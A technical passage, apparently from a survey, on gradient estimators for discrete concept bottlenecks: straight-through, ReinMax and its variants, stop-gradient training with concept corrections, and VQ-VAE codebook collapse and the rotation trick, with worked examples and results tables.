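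Arya and colleagues had to extend the system to cover REINFORCE. Both runs use the same sampled value, and only its weight changes, from 1 to the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The derivative of that ratio is the score. RLOO couples two independent samples, and a related method, DisARM, uses two samples that tend to take opposite values. Describing all these methods in terms of coupled runs separates the choice of coupling from the choice of how accurately to average over the differences, so a programmer can improve the averaging without redesigning the coupling.

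### When an unbiased method is affordable

The cost depends on how many values each concept has, how many concepts there are, and how much computation one pass through the label predictor takes. For yes/no concepts and the additive loss used above, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Passes, 10 concepts | Passes, 112 concepts | Noise relative to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 1,024 | 5 × 10^33 | None |
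| One sample, flipping every concept | 11 | 113 | None for this loss |
| Score function, 100 samples | 100 | 100 | 0.3 for 10 concepts, 1.05 for 112 |
| Straight-through | 1 | 1 | None for this loss, but biased for curved losses |

Whether 113 passes are too many depends on the label predictor. A linear layer from 112 concepts to 200 species takes 22,400 multiplications, so 113 passes take about 2.5 million. ResNet-18, a small image network, takes about 1.8 billion for one photograph. Flipping each concept in turn would therefore add well under 1% to the computation. An exact sum over ten yes/no concepts takes about as little computation, but one over 20 would take more than twice as much as the image network.

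A reasonable way to choose a method is to start with the number of possible combinations of concept values, counting only the concepts that need a gradient from the label. If there are at most a few thousand combinations and the label predictor is small, the exact sum is the obvious choice. If there are too many combinations but the label predictor is still small, a hundred passes are usually better used for flipping concepts than for score-function samples, because flipping avoids most of the noise that the concepts cause for one another. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline is the natural choice when there are only a handful of concepts and the label predictor has no useful derivatives. When the label predictor is a large network, even a second pass may take too much compute, and a biased estimator that needs only one pass is hard to avoid.

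## Bias, variance and corrected straight-through estimators

Liu and colleagues analyzed the plain straight-through estimator and introduced ReinMax, a middle ground between it and the unbiased methods. Like the plain estimator, ReinMax needs only one pass through the label predictor. It removes part of the bias but has more variance, which two newer estimators are designed to reduce.

### What the plain estimator computes on average

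For logit k, the exact gradient is π_k times the average of f_k − f_i. Here i is the value that the model draws, and f_k − f_i is how much the loss would change if the model had drawn k instead. Liu and colleagues prove that the average straight-through gradient has the same form, with an approximation in place of each difference:

f_k − f_i ≈ g_k − g_i

where both slopes come from corner i, the one-hot vector that the model passed on. The theorem assumes that the model samples its choice and that the temperature is 1.

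The approximation extends the slope at corner i in a straight line to corner k. This is the forward Euler method from numerical analysis, a first-order approximation that is exact when the loss is linear. Its error comes from changes in the slope between the two corners. The proof starts from the estimator, which multiplies each slope g_k by the derivative of π_k and adds up the results. Because the probabilities always sum to 1, their derivatives sum to zero, so subtracting g_i from every slope leaves the total unchanged.

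Earlier proofs either covered only yes/no variables or changed the estimator. The changed version divides each draw's gradient by n times the probability of the drawn value, where n is the number of possible values. Liu and colleagues advise against this division because it is unstable. With three possible values, for example, it would multiply the gradient by about 33 when the drawn value has a probability of 0.01.

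In the running example, the straight-through gradients for the three possible draws average to (0.09, −0.006, −0.084), whereas the exact gradient is (−0.15, −0.39, 0.54). The signs for the first and third logits are wrong, and the value for the second is 65 times too small. More draws would not help, because they only bring the estimate closer to the wrong average.

This average equals the gradient of the soft bottleneck on the same numbers. The two match for every quadratic loss, because the slope of such a loss changes linearly with the concept vector. The average slope over the corners is then the slope at the average vector, π. With a squared error, straight-through training of a sampled hard bottleneck therefore follows, on average, the gradient of the loss on blended concepts, which its label predictor never receives.

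The straight-through gradient thus leaves out the variance of the score, the other part of the expected loss. The gradient vanishes near the probabilities (0.46, 0.31, 0.23), the same misleading blend at which soft training stops.

### ReinMax: using the slopes at both corners

A better approximation of f_k − f_i averages the slopes at the two ends:

| Change of value | True change in loss | Slope at the start | Slope at the end | Mean of the slopes |
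|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to second | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| First to third | 3 | −6 | 12 | 3 |
| Second to third | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Liu and colleagues take this from Heun's method for differential equations. *Beyond ReinMax* gives a simpler geometric reading, in which the change in loss between two corners is the area under the graph of the slope along the line joining them. Euler's method approximates this area by a rectangle, and averaging the slopes at the two ends approximates it by a trapezium. The trapezium is exact when the slope changes at a constant rate, as it does for any quadratic loss.

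The difficulty is that one backward pass gives the slopes at only one corner. Over many draws, however, the model visits both ends of every pair. ReinMax adds half of a pair's contribution when the model draws one end and half when it draws the other. Gourevitch and colleagues reduce the estimator to a compact matrix formula. Written out for a draw of value i, with ḡ as the average slope π₁g₁ + π₂g₂ + π₃g₃, it is

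- for the drawn value: ½ × (g_i − ḡ)
- for every other value k: ½ × π_k × (g_k − g_i)

In the running example this gives:

| Value drawn | Probability | Plain straight-through | ReinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | (0.9, −0.06, −0.84) | (0.9, −0.3, −0.6) |
| Second | 0.3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Third | 0.2 | (−1.8, 0.12, 1.68) | (−3, −1.2, 4.2) |
| Average | | (0.09, −0.006, −0.084) | (−0.15, −0.39, 0.54) |

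The ReinMax average is the exact gradient, but single draws can still be misleading. When the model draws the first value, descent raises the third logit most, as it does with the plain estimator. The average is still correct because the occasional draw of the third value has a much stronger opposite effect. A bottleneck that uses argmax in the forward pass does not make those draws. The estimator would return (0.9, −0.3, −0.6) at every step until the argmax changed, so the average is guaranteed to be exact only when concepts are sampled.

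For a yes/no concept, ReinMax multiplies the slope by half the probability of the value that the model did not draw. The binary unit from the earlier sections is on with probability 0.2 and off with probability 0.8, and its slope is 12 when on and −6 when off. The ReinMax estimate is therefore 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 when the unit is on and −6 × 0.1 = −0.6 when it is off. Weighted by these probabilities, the estimates average 0.48, which is the exact gradient. The plain straight-through estimator averages −0.38.

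The same formulas describe Gumbel-Rao, which averages the Gumbel-Softmax derivative over many noise vectors, in the limit as its temperature approaches 0. In that limit only ties between two noisy logits contribute, and half of the near-ties fall on each side. On the binary unit, Gumbel-Rao at a temperature of 0.01 has an average of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 2.1, close to the 0.48 and 2.2 of ReinMax, which draws no noise vectors.

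In code, ReinMax takes a few more lines than the plain estimator:

```
p0 = softmax(logits)
D  = sample_onehot(p0)
p1 = (D + softmax(logits / tau)) / 2
p1 = softmax(logits + stopgrad(log(p1) - logits))
p2 = 2 * p1 - 0.5 * p0
D  = D + p2 - stopgrad(p2)
```

The third line computes the midpoint between the one-hot sample and the probabilities. The fourth line leaves those numbers unchanged but gives them the derivative of a softmax at the midpoint. The label predictor still receives a one-hot vector. Liu and colleagues measured 5.2 seconds per epoch on their digit autoencoder with either estimator.

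#### Losses that are not quadratic

Most concept bottlenecks use cross-entropy, for which ReinMax is only approximate. In the earlier example, where the species scores were 0, c and 3c − 1 and the second species was correct, the slope of the loss is −0.11 at c = 0 and 1.24 at c = 1. The mean of these slopes is 0.56, close to the true change in the loss of 0.55.

With larger weights, ReinMax can get the sign wrong too. Suppose the scores are 2, 10c and 15c − 2, again with the second species correct. Switching the concept on raises the loss from 2.14 to 3.05, but the slopes at the two ends are −8.59 and 4.76. Their mean is −1.91, so descent on the ReinMax gradient switches the concept on. The loss drops steeply just after c = 0, levels out and then rises over a longer stretch, which the two end slopes don't capture.

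More accurate rules need more information. Simpson's rule uses the slope halfway between two corners, so the label predictor would have to process that midpoint, which a hard bottleneck never produces. Fitting a cubic curve requires second derivatives of the loss. *Beyond ReinMax* also tried weighting the two corners unequally, but training worked best with equal weights.

### How much the correction helps in practice

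Liu and colleagues tested ReinMax on 128 binary units with the loss (b − 0.45)² from the REBAR experiments. The slope of this loss is −0.9 when a unit is off and 1.1 when it is on. The expected slope is zero when the unit's probability of being on is 0.45, so the plain estimator stalls there. The unweighted mean of the two slopes is 0.1, which equals the increase in loss from switching the unit on, so ReinMax drives the probability towards 0. ReinMax also came close to the optimum when the exponent was 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, although it is not exact for those losses in general.

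The group also trained autoencoders that compress handwritten digits into a discrete code. The smallest code had four variables with eight values each, so the group could compute the exact gradient by summing over all 4,096 combinations. ReinMax stayed closer to the direction of the exact gradient throughout training than the other estimators did. The gain was smaller on ListOps, where the model has to discover the structure of nested arithmetic-like expressions. Test accuracy was 68.1% for ReinMax, 67.3% for straight-through Gumbel-Softmax and 66.3% for the plain estimator. The first two differ by less than the spread between training runs.

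ReinMax also beat several unbiased methods on autoencoders with binary codes. On handwritten digits, its training loss was 97.8, compared with 100.5 for RODEO, a score-function method with elaborate variance reduction. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the losses were 107.5 for ReinMax and 115.0 for RODEO. The unbiased methods did better on simpler problems with fewer variables and larger batches. According to Liu and colleagues, this pattern arises because a score-function estimate uses one number from each pass, the loss, whereas ReinMax uses a slope for every value.

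Gourevitch and colleagues report less favourable results for ReinMax. It did substantially worse than the plain estimator in their image-steering test, though the plain estimator did much worse than ReinMax when they steered the weak Sudoku model. The difference between the two losses may explain this. The Sudoku loss adds up squared errors in the digit counts, so it is quadratic and ReinMax is exact on average. The image loss passes 576 discrete codes, each with 16,384 possible values, through a decoder and a network that compares the picture with the prompt. Interpolating linearly between two codes gives little information about such a loss, and extra variance does more harm with so many values.

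A label predictor with one linear layer is much closer to the Sudoku case. Its loss is smooth, and unless the weights are large, its slope changes gradually between "absent" and "present".

### The price in variance

*Beyond ReinMax* measured the scatter on the smallest digit autoencoder after 50 epochs of training, using fixed images and 1,024 draws of the code. The standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the plain estimator.

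Most of the difference comes from unlikely draws. The plain estimator multiplies every logit's gradient by that logit's probability, whichever value the model draws. ReinMax omits this factor for the drawn value. If a concept has a 2% probability of being present and the model draws "present", the plain estimator multiplies the slope by 0.02 and ReinMax multiplies it by 0.49. To confirm this, *Beyond ReinMax* replaced the sampled vector in the midpoint with the argmax. The standard deviation fell to 2.9, but the bias rose so much that the modified estimator did not work.

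In the running example, the variance of one draw, summed over the three logits, is 1.96 for the plain estimator and 5.78 for ReinMax. Averaging several draws reduces the variance but not the bias, and the plain estimator's squared bias is 0.59. With up to six draws per photograph, the plain estimator therefore has the lower mean squared error relative to the exact gradient. From seven draws on, ReinMax has the lower error, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues already use 100 draws.

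For this one concept, a score-function estimate with the mean loss as its baseline does better than either, since it is unbiased and has a variance of 1.38. ReinMax does better when many concepts share a loss. For the additive loss over 112 yes/no concepts, the noise of a score-function estimate was about 10.5 times the gradient. ReinMax's noise comes only from the concept's own draw, and when each concept has a probability of 0.1, that noise is 1.3 times the gradient. The plain estimator is exact for this linear loss. ReinMax is most useful when the label predictor is too large to evaluate with each concept flipped in turn.

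### ReinMax-Rao and ReinMax-CV

ReinMax is equal to twice a plain straight-through gradient at the midpoint probabilities, minus half of one at the original probabilities. The midpoint changes with every draw, so the first part causes most of the scatter. *Beyond ReinMax* proposes two ways to steady it:

- **ReinMax-Rao** replaces the midpoint gradient with a Gumbel-Rao estimate at the same midpoint. This lowers the variance and adds some bias.
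- **ReinMax-CV** keeps the midpoint gradient and adds a control variate, a correction that should average to zero. The correction is the difference between a Gumbel-Rao estimate and an ordinary Gumbel-Softmax estimate, multiplied by an adjustable strength.

In measurements on the small autoencoder, ReinMax had the least bias and the most variance of the three estimators, ReinMax-Rao had the most bias and the least variance, and ReinMax-CV fell in between. Even ReinMax-Rao had less bias than the estimators that preceded ReinMax.

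In theory, ReinMax-CV should have no more bias than ReinMax. The paper attributes the extra bias to the way public code holds the Gumbel-Rao noise fixed, but holding the noise fixed does not by itself change the average. Another possible cause is that the midpoint depends on the draw, so noise that is consistent with the draw at the original logits has a different distribution from noise that is consistent with it at the midpoint.

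The printed formulas for the two estimators probably each contain a misprint, so they are worth checking before implementation. The ReinMax-CV formula lacks the factor of 2 on the midpoint gradient, so it doesn't reduce to ReinMax when the correction is switched off. The ReinMax-Rao formula evaluates both parts at the midpoint.

The effect on training was small. The table gives the training loss on handwritten digits, averaged over six sizes of code; lower is better.

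| Estimator | Liu and colleagues | *Beyond ReinMax* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain straight-through | 116.7 | 121.0 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, straight-through | 105.2 | 105.4 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 107.1 | 108.3 |
| ReinMax | 103.2 | 103.4 |
| ReinMax-Rao | – | 103.4 |
| ReinMax-CV | – | 103.3 |

Replacing the plain estimator with ReinMax lowers the loss by more than 13 points, and the newer versions improve on ReinMax by at most 0.1. The two papers' results for the plain estimator differ almost entirely because of one code size, where the loss was 112.6 in one paper and 136.7 in the other with the same published settings.

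ReinMax-Rao did best on the two codes with the most values per variable, 16 and 64, where it beat ReinMax by 0.4 and 0.9. CUB's belly-colour group has 15 values, about as many as the smaller of these, so ReinMax-Rao may be worth trying on groups like it. Both newer estimators draw 100 noise vectors per sample and take about three times as long as ReinMax.

### Which temperature to use

Lowering the temperature reduces bias in straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. It has no comparable benefit for the plain straight-through estimator or ReinMax, because their respective first-order and second-order theorems do not involve temperature. For these two estimators, raising the temperature smooths the gradient but makes it somewhat less accurate.

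Liu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. On the digit autoencoders, the best temperatures were between 0.3 and 0.7 for straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, and between 1.3 and 1.5 for the plain estimator and ReinMax. The search stopped at 1.5, which worked best for most code sizes, so the best value may be higher.

A higher temperature probably helps because it keeps confident units trainable. For a yes/no concept with a probability of 0.02, the plain estimator multiplies the slope by 0.020 at a temperature of 1 and by 0.055 at a temperature of 2. For a concept at 0.5, the factor falls from 0.25 to 0.125, so the difference between confident and uncertain concepts shrinks. The forward pass still samples at a temperature of 1, so the concept probabilities keep their meaning.

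A programmer who replaces Gumbel-Softmax with ReinMax should not keep the old temperature schedule. When Liu and colleagues made this swap in a program that searches for good network designs, they replaced the schedule, which ran from 10 down to 0.1, with a fixed temperature of 1. The chosen networks classified images more accurately, by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points on three datasets, although the group also changed the weight decay.

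### Does training converge?

Training with a biased gradient estimator can still reach a good solution, as it did on the third step of the running example. Most theory on this question comes from work on quantised networks, which restrict weights or activations to a few values to save memory and computation. Yin and colleagues showed that, with unlimited Gaussian data and a suitable backward function, the average straight-through gradient in a small network with binary activations correlates positively with the true gradient. Real training sets are finite, which makes the loss a step function with no useful gradient to compare against.

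#### How many samples are enough

*Beyond Discreteness* (Jeong, Xin and Yin, 2025) gives the first guarantees for finite data. Its network applies one filter of n binary weights to m patches of an input, turns each response into 0 or 1, and sums the results using fixed, known output weights. A hidden filter of the same kind generates the labels, possibly with noise, and training has to recover that filter. Training updates a real number for each weight, but the network uses only its sign.

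The proof shows that the straight-through gradient is close to a multiple of w − w\*, where w is the current filter and w\* the hidden one, so a weight with the wrong sign gets a strong push in the right direction, while a weight with the right sign gets only a small push, caused by noise and the limited sample. Let ρ be the largest possible ratio of the small push to the strong one. If ρ is below 0.2 and the step size is constant, a weight that takes the wrong sign regains the right one after one step and keeps it for at least (1 − 2ρ)/ρ steps. At ρ = 0.1, the weight has the right sign for at least eight steps for each step with the wrong sign.

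With a number of samples proportional to n², the sign that each weight has most often during training is then correct. The proof requires a number proportional to n⁴ for all the weights to be correct at the same time, although n² seemed to be enough in experiments. When the output weights are all equal, both bounds also grow with m².

If the labels are noisy, training does not stay at the solution. Jeong and colleagues prove that the weights repeatedly reach the hidden filter and, with probability at least about one half, also repeatedly leave it. A concept choice can keep flipping in the same way, so averaging over recent training steps, or choosing the best saved version on validation data, is a sensible precaution.

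The guarantees assume Gaussian inputs with a mean of zero. In experiments with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, or equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, training rarely found the hidden filter, and more samples did not help. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation improved the results a lot. The rescaled inputs were still far from Gaussian, so the non-zero mean was probably the main problem. Normalisation also raised the training accuracy of a small binary image network on handwritten digits from about 30%, where it had been stuck, to about 96%. Normalising the features that enter a concept layer may help too, but this experiment did not include a concept layer.

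#### Plateaus in training

Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, describe the whole course of training instead of its end point. They study linear regression with quantised weights and inputs, where training uses each example once. As the number of inputs grows without limit, the random path of training converges to the solution of a differential equation, which predicts the error on new data throughout training.

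The predicted error stays on a plateau, then drops sharply and levels off. The plateau's length depends on the range of the quantised values. With very few quantisation levels, the error can also rise and fall along the way. To keep the equations simple enough to analyse, the group assumes that the part of the weights unrelated to the true solution behaves like Gaussian noise.

Simulations with 3,000 inputs closely matched the predicted distribution of the weights. Each weight could be −2, 0 or 2, and the true value was 1. The underlying real numbers clustered around 1, also the threshold between 0 and 2. Small updates could therefore keep flipping the quantised weight, much like the thresholded binary unit that kept switching on and off.

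#### From quantised networks to concepts

These results apply only partly to concept choices. A quantised weight is the same for every example, so its updates add up over the whole dataset, and errors from single examples can cancel out. But a concept value belongs to one photograph, and the network recomputes its logit each time from parameters that thousands of other photographs also change.

The binary responses in Jeong and colleagues' network are closer to yes/no concepts, but they all come from one shared filter, so they resemble one concept evaluated on many patches more than 112 different concepts. The network's output weights are also fixed at their true values, whereas in a concept bottleneck the label predictor learns at the same time as the concepts. The predictor can then lower the loss by adapting to a wrong concept, without the concept being corrected.

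Generalisation theory has a similar limit. Ichikawa and colleagues, surveying earlier work, report that some analyses give tighter bounds on the error of low-precision models on new data. Those bounds concern models whose weights take few bits to describe, but a hard concept bottleneck normally keeps its weights at full precision and makes only the concept values discrete.

Even a guarantee of low label error would not ensure that the concepts match their names. An unannotated binary concept can swap its 0s and 1s without changing the predicted label if the label predictor's weights change to compensate. For annotated concepts, the concept loss determines which value means "present".

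## Using stop-gradient to choose which loss trains which part

All the methods so far try to carry the gradient of the label loss past the argmax. Stop-gradient can instead keep that gradient from reaching the concept predictor. The straight-through formula also contains a stop-gradient, but there it helps supply a substitute gradient where the true one is zero.

The running example shows the difference. The annotated value is the second one, and the concept loss has weight λ = 1:

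| Label predictor receives | Gradient of the label loss | With the concept loss added |
|---|---|---|
| probs | (0.09, −0.006, −0.084) | (0.59, −0.706, 0.116) |
| stopgrad(probs) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) |
| hard | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) |
| hard + probs − stopgrad(probs) | (0.9, −0.06, −0.84) | (1.4, −0.76, −0.64) |

Stop-gradient changes the training of a soft bottleneck but is redundant in a hard one, because the argmax already blocks the gradient. Including it still makes clear that the programmer meant to block the gradient.

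Blocking the task gradient can make sense for annotated concepts, because the concept loss alone can train them. Unannotated concepts have no concept loss, so without the task gradient they would stay at their random starting values.

### Annotated concepts need no estimator

When stop-gradient blocks the label gradient, one step of size 1 on the concept loss raises the probability of the second value from 0.3 to 0.56. Argmax then picks that value, and the label loss falls from 1 to 0. This requires no temperature or sampling, and the gradient is unbiased. The weight λ now only scales the concept predictor's steps, so it hardly matters with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients.

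The remaining decision is whether to train the label predictor on the annotated concepts or the predicted ones. Suppose species A always has a yellow belly and a yellow throat, and species B has neither. The concept predictor is right about the belly 95% of the time and about the throat 60% of the time, and its errors are independent.

The belly and throat concepts always agree in the annotations, so training a label predictor on them doesn't favor either one. If their weights start equal, they stay equal, and when the predicted belly and throat disagree, the label prediction is no better than chance. A label predictor trained on predicted concepts learns how reliable each one is. The belly shifts its logit for species A by 2.94 in either direction and the throat by only 0.41, so its answer always matches the belly.

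| Label predictor | Accuracy, no correction | Throat corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true concepts | 77.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Trained on predicted concepts | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Trained on true concepts, averaged over sampled concepts | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Training the label predictor on predicted concepts helps until a user intervenes. The predictor has learned to give the throat concept little weight, and it still does so after a person has checked that concept.

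Havasi and colleagues use the method in the last row of the table for their basic hard model. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, averaging over samples from them already accounts for reliability. When the predicted belly is yellow and the predicted throat is not, species A gets a probability of 0.675, so the prediction follows the belly. If a user then confirms a yellow throat on a bird whose belly the model has misjudged, species A is still the more likely prediction, but only at 0.525.

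Koh and colleagues found the same trade-off on knee x-rays. Without corrections, their independently trained model had a typical error of 0.435 grades, against 0.418 for the sequentially trained one, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. When they replaced all ten concepts with true values, the independent model was better. They explain that, after a full correction, its label predictor receives exactly the kind of concept vector it saw in training.

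On the birds, sequential training brought no advantage even without corrections, with a label error of 24.3% against 24.0%. This may be because a network makes fewer concept mistakes on the photographs it was trained on than on new ones, so the label predictor adapts to an error rate that is too low. Predicting each training photograph's concepts with a network that has not seen that photograph would avoid this, but it would require training several concept predictors.

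### An extra loss on true concepts

Joint training has the same weakness under correction as sequential training, because its label predictor also learns from predicted concepts. Park adds a third loss to the latent class model to counter this:

total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss + α × label loss on the true concepts

For the third term, the label predictor runs a second time, on the annotated concept vector. This vector doesn't depend on the concept predictor, so the term trains only the label predictor and needs no stop-gradient. The term also makes it harder for the label predictor to compensate for a wrong concept choice by changing the weight on the chosen value, because the loss on photographs where that value is correct moves the weight back.

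Park tested the loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 143 concepts that an image-text model had annotated. The measure is label accuracy averaged over a whole series of corrections, in which a simulated user always fixes the most uncertain concept next:

| Model | Without the extra loss | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard model | 81.9% | 82.9% |
| Stochastic model | 83.0% | 84.0% |
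| Latent class model | 82.7% | 84.5% |

Accuracy without corrections hardly changed in any of the three. In Park's main comparison, the latent class model leads the ordinary hard model by 2.5 points on this dataset and the stochastic model by 1.5, but the other models' scores there match their scores without the extra loss. When every model is trained with that loss, the leads shrink to 1.6 and 0.5 points.

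A small α gives most of the benefit. With α = 0.3 the latent class model reached 84.2%, and raising α to 3 added only another 0.4 points. Calibration got worse, though. The average gap between the model's confidence in the label and its actual accuracy grew from 5.3 percentage points with α = 0 to 7.2 with α = 3.

The extra loss seems a good default for any jointly trained hard bottleneck with annotations. It requires one more pass through a small label predictor, and it prepares the model for the inputs users will give it.

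### What the concepts miss without the task

The concept loss penalises all mistakes alike, regardless of how much they affect the label prediction. If only beak colour separates two similar species, an error on beak colour harms the label prediction far more than an error on wing pattern. The label loss would direct more of the network's limited capacity to beak colour.

Joint training cut the label error of Koh and colleagues' bird models from about 24% to 19.9%, which suggests that the effect can be large. But those models pass logits to the label predictor, so some of the gain may come from leakage. On the x-rays, joint and sequential training gave the same error.

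Park's experiments give cleaner evidence, because the concepts are hard. Raising λ makes the concept loss dominate, which comes close to cutting the label gradient. As λ went from 0.1 to 3, label accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75.0% to 69.3%, while per-concept accuracy rose only from 86.1% to 86.4%. Average label accuracy under correction also fell, from 85.1% to 84.2%. So on this dataset, letting the task influence the concepts raised label accuracy by nearly six points and did no visible harm to interventions.

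The average over 143 concepts could still hide a large drop in the accuracy of a single concept. If one concept fell from 86% accuracy to 50%, no better than chance, the average would fall by only 0.25 points. Anyone who lets the label loss shape the concepts should therefore check the accuracy of each concept as well as the mean.

Some losses have nothing to do with gradients. If the concept list leaves out a feature that the label depends on, no training scheme can put that feature into the annotated concepts without changing their meaning. Havasi and colleagues measure this with a completeness score:

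completeness = information about the label in the concepts / information about the label in the concepts and the input together

The score is 1 when the photograph adds nothing to the annotated concepts. The model also has added binary concepts that are not annotated. The score is estimated by comparing how well the label predictor does when these extra concepts come from the photograph with how well it does when a small network guesses them from the annotated concepts.

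On the bird data, the score reached 1 before they had added all the concept groups, but accuracy on true concepts kept rising as they added the rest. They suggest that the model gets no information from some concepts, such as the colour of a belly hidden in the photograph, until a person supplies them.

The gradient cut can also apply to only part of the bottleneck. In their model, the label loss trains the unannotated concepts through REINFORCE but does not train the annotated ones.

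### Vector quantisation: concepts without annotations

When no concept has annotations, the task loss has to train them all. The best-known method for this came from generative modelling. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder with a discrete bottleneck. It learns to reconstruct its input, but a label loss could replace the reconstruction loss.

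The encoder, which serves as the concept predictor, outputs a vector z. The model keeps a codebook of K vectors, e₁ to e_K, with the same dimension as z. It finds the code nearest to z and passes that code to the decoder. With 512 codes, each choice carries 9 bits, regardless of the code vector's dimension.

Choosing the nearest code is equivalent to taking an argmax. The squared distance from z to e_j is |z|² − 2z·e_j + |e_j|², and |z|² is the same for every code, so the nearest code is the one with the largest value of 2z·e_j − |e_j|². These values act as logits, and the choice has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, as with any argmax.

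The VQ-VAE therefore copies the gradient. The slope of the loss at the chosen code becomes the gradient for z, which takes one line:

```
q = z + stopgrad(e_k - z)
```

This is a straight-through estimator that skips the derivative of softmax. Copying the gradient to z makes sense because z and the codes lie in the same space, so a direction that improves the code is also meaningful for z.

#### Three losses and what each one trains

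The line above puts the code inside the stop-gradient, so the task never trains the codebook. Two more losses connect the codes to the encoder:

total loss = task loss + |stopgrad(z) − e_k|² + β × |z − stopgrad(e_k)|²

The middle term is the codebook loss. It treats z as fixed and pulls the chosen code towards it. The last term, the commitment loss, treats the code as fixed and pulls z towards the code. (In the original paper, the first term is a log-likelihood printed without its minus sign.)

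The running example fits this scheme if the three values become codes on a line, at 0, 1 and 3, and the decoder outputs the code itself as the score. The correct label is again 1. Suppose the encoder outputs z = 0.4. The nearest code is 0, so the task loss is 1, with a slope of −2. With β = 0.25, the gradients are:

| Loss | Gradient for z | Gradient for the chosen code |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | −2 | 0 |
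| Codebook loss | 0 | −0.8 |
| Commitment loss | 0.2 | 0 |

A descent step of size 0.1 moves z to 0.58 and the first code to 0.08. The second code is now the nearest, and the task loss drops to 0. With one-hot vectors, the straight-through estimator favoured the third value on these numbers. Here the codes lie in order along the line, so z reaches 1 before it reaches 3. A larger step can still select the third code, since a step of size 1 would move z to 2.2, where that code is the nearest.

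Without the stop-gradients, the last two terms would be the same squared distance, which would pull z and the code towards each other equally. The stop-gradients let the two pulls have different strengths. With β = 0.25, the loss pulls the code towards z four times as strongly as it pulls z towards the code. Van den Oord and colleagues added the commitment loss because the encoder's outputs can otherwise keep growing while the codes lag behind. Their results hardly changed for β between 0.1 and 2.

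A moving average can replace the codebook loss. If n encoder outputs chose a code in the current batch, the update is

- N ← γN + (1 − γ) × n
- m ← γm + (1 − γ) × (sum of those outputs)
- code ← m / N

With γ = 0.99, each code follows the average of the outputs that have recently chosen it, as in k-means clustering.

Van den Oord and colleagues compared the VQ-VAE with VIMCO, a score-function method, using 50 samples per image for VIMCO. On small photographs, the VQ-VAE needed 4.67 bits per pixel value, VIMCO needed 5.14, and a model with a continuous bottleneck needed 4.51. They also tried a softened choice of code that was meant to harden during training. This failed when they trained from scratch, because the decoder always learned to undo the softening and the bottleneck never became discrete. Maddison and colleagues had seen the same problem with blends at high temperatures.

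### Codebook collapse

In the example, the third code is at 3. If the encoder's outputs all lie between 0 and 1, no output is assigned to it. None of the three losses then gives it a gradient, so it stays at 3, unused. This is codebook collapse, in which the model uses only a fraction of its codes. In a concept bottleneck, some concept values would never occur.

The problem of unused codes is worst in large codebooks, according to *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026). In *Finite Scalar Quantization*, Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023) found that their image models used less than half of the codebook once it had more than 2,048 codes, and never used more than about 1,024 codes from the larger codebooks. In a model that estimates depth from photographs, switching off a routine that replaces unused codes cut usage from 99% to 0.78%, or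 about 32 of 4,096 codes.

Recent papers give different causes for collapse. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) attributes it to the nearest-code rule, which does not guarantee that every code receives an output. On this account, collapse eases only if the codes are distributed like the encoder's outputs, so the paper adds a loss that matches the two distributions. *NSVQ* (2026) attributes collapse to the encoder changing during training while only the chosen codes follow it. The two explanations are compatible, since a codebook that matches the encoder's outputs at first can stop matching them as the encoder changes.

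To address these problems, *NSVQ* replaces dead codes while the encoder is still drifting, then freezes the encoder. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to keep unused codes moving. One passes the encoder's drift on to codes that no output has chosen. The other computes the whole codebook with a small transformer, so every update moves all the codes. Both methods used nearly the whole codebook on a dataset of celebrity portraits.

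Simpler measures also work. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) replaces any code recently assigned to few encoder outputs with an average of recent outputs, which improved reconstruction. Shortening the code vectors from 64 numbers to 16, and using the numbers saved to add more codes, improved it further.

#### The rotation trick

Copying the gradient gives every output that chose the same code the same push, whether it lies next to the code or at the edge of the region. Fifty, Junkins and colleagues (2024), in *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick*, make the push depend on the position. They write the code as a rotated and rescaled version of z:

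q = stopgrad(|e_k| / |z| × R) × z

Here R is the rotation that turns z into the direction of e_k. The forward value is still exactly the code. The backward pass applies the reverse rotation to the gradient, so the gradient makes the same angle with z as it made with the code.

Suppose the code is (1, 0) and the encoder output is (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.63 away. If the task gradient gives a step of 0.5 away from the origin, that step would take the code to (1.5, 0). A copied gradient moves the encoder output to (1.3, 0.6), which is still 0.63 from the code's new position. A rotated gradient moves the output along its own direction to (1.2, 0.9), which is 0.95 away. If the step is towards the origin instead, the distance is 0.63 with the copied gradient and 0.32 with the rotated one. The rotation therefore pushes outlying outputs further from their code, perhaps towards an unused code, or draws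 them closer to it, depending on the direction of the step.

Fifty and colleagues tested the trick in 11 settings. The table shows two of them, both on ImageNet photographs. FID measures how much the rebuilt images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Gradient for the encoder | 8,192 codes: usage | FID | 16,384 codes: usage | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 100% | 19.0 | 2% | 5.0 |
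| Gumbel-Softmax | 39% | 28.6 | 12% | 1.7 |
| Exact gradient at z | 84% | 25.4 | – | – |
| Rotated | 99% | 16.5 | 27% | 1.1 |

The gradient in the third row comes from a second pass in which the decoder receives z itself. It is exact only for an ordinary autoencoder with a continuous bottleneck, and training on it made the discrete model worse.

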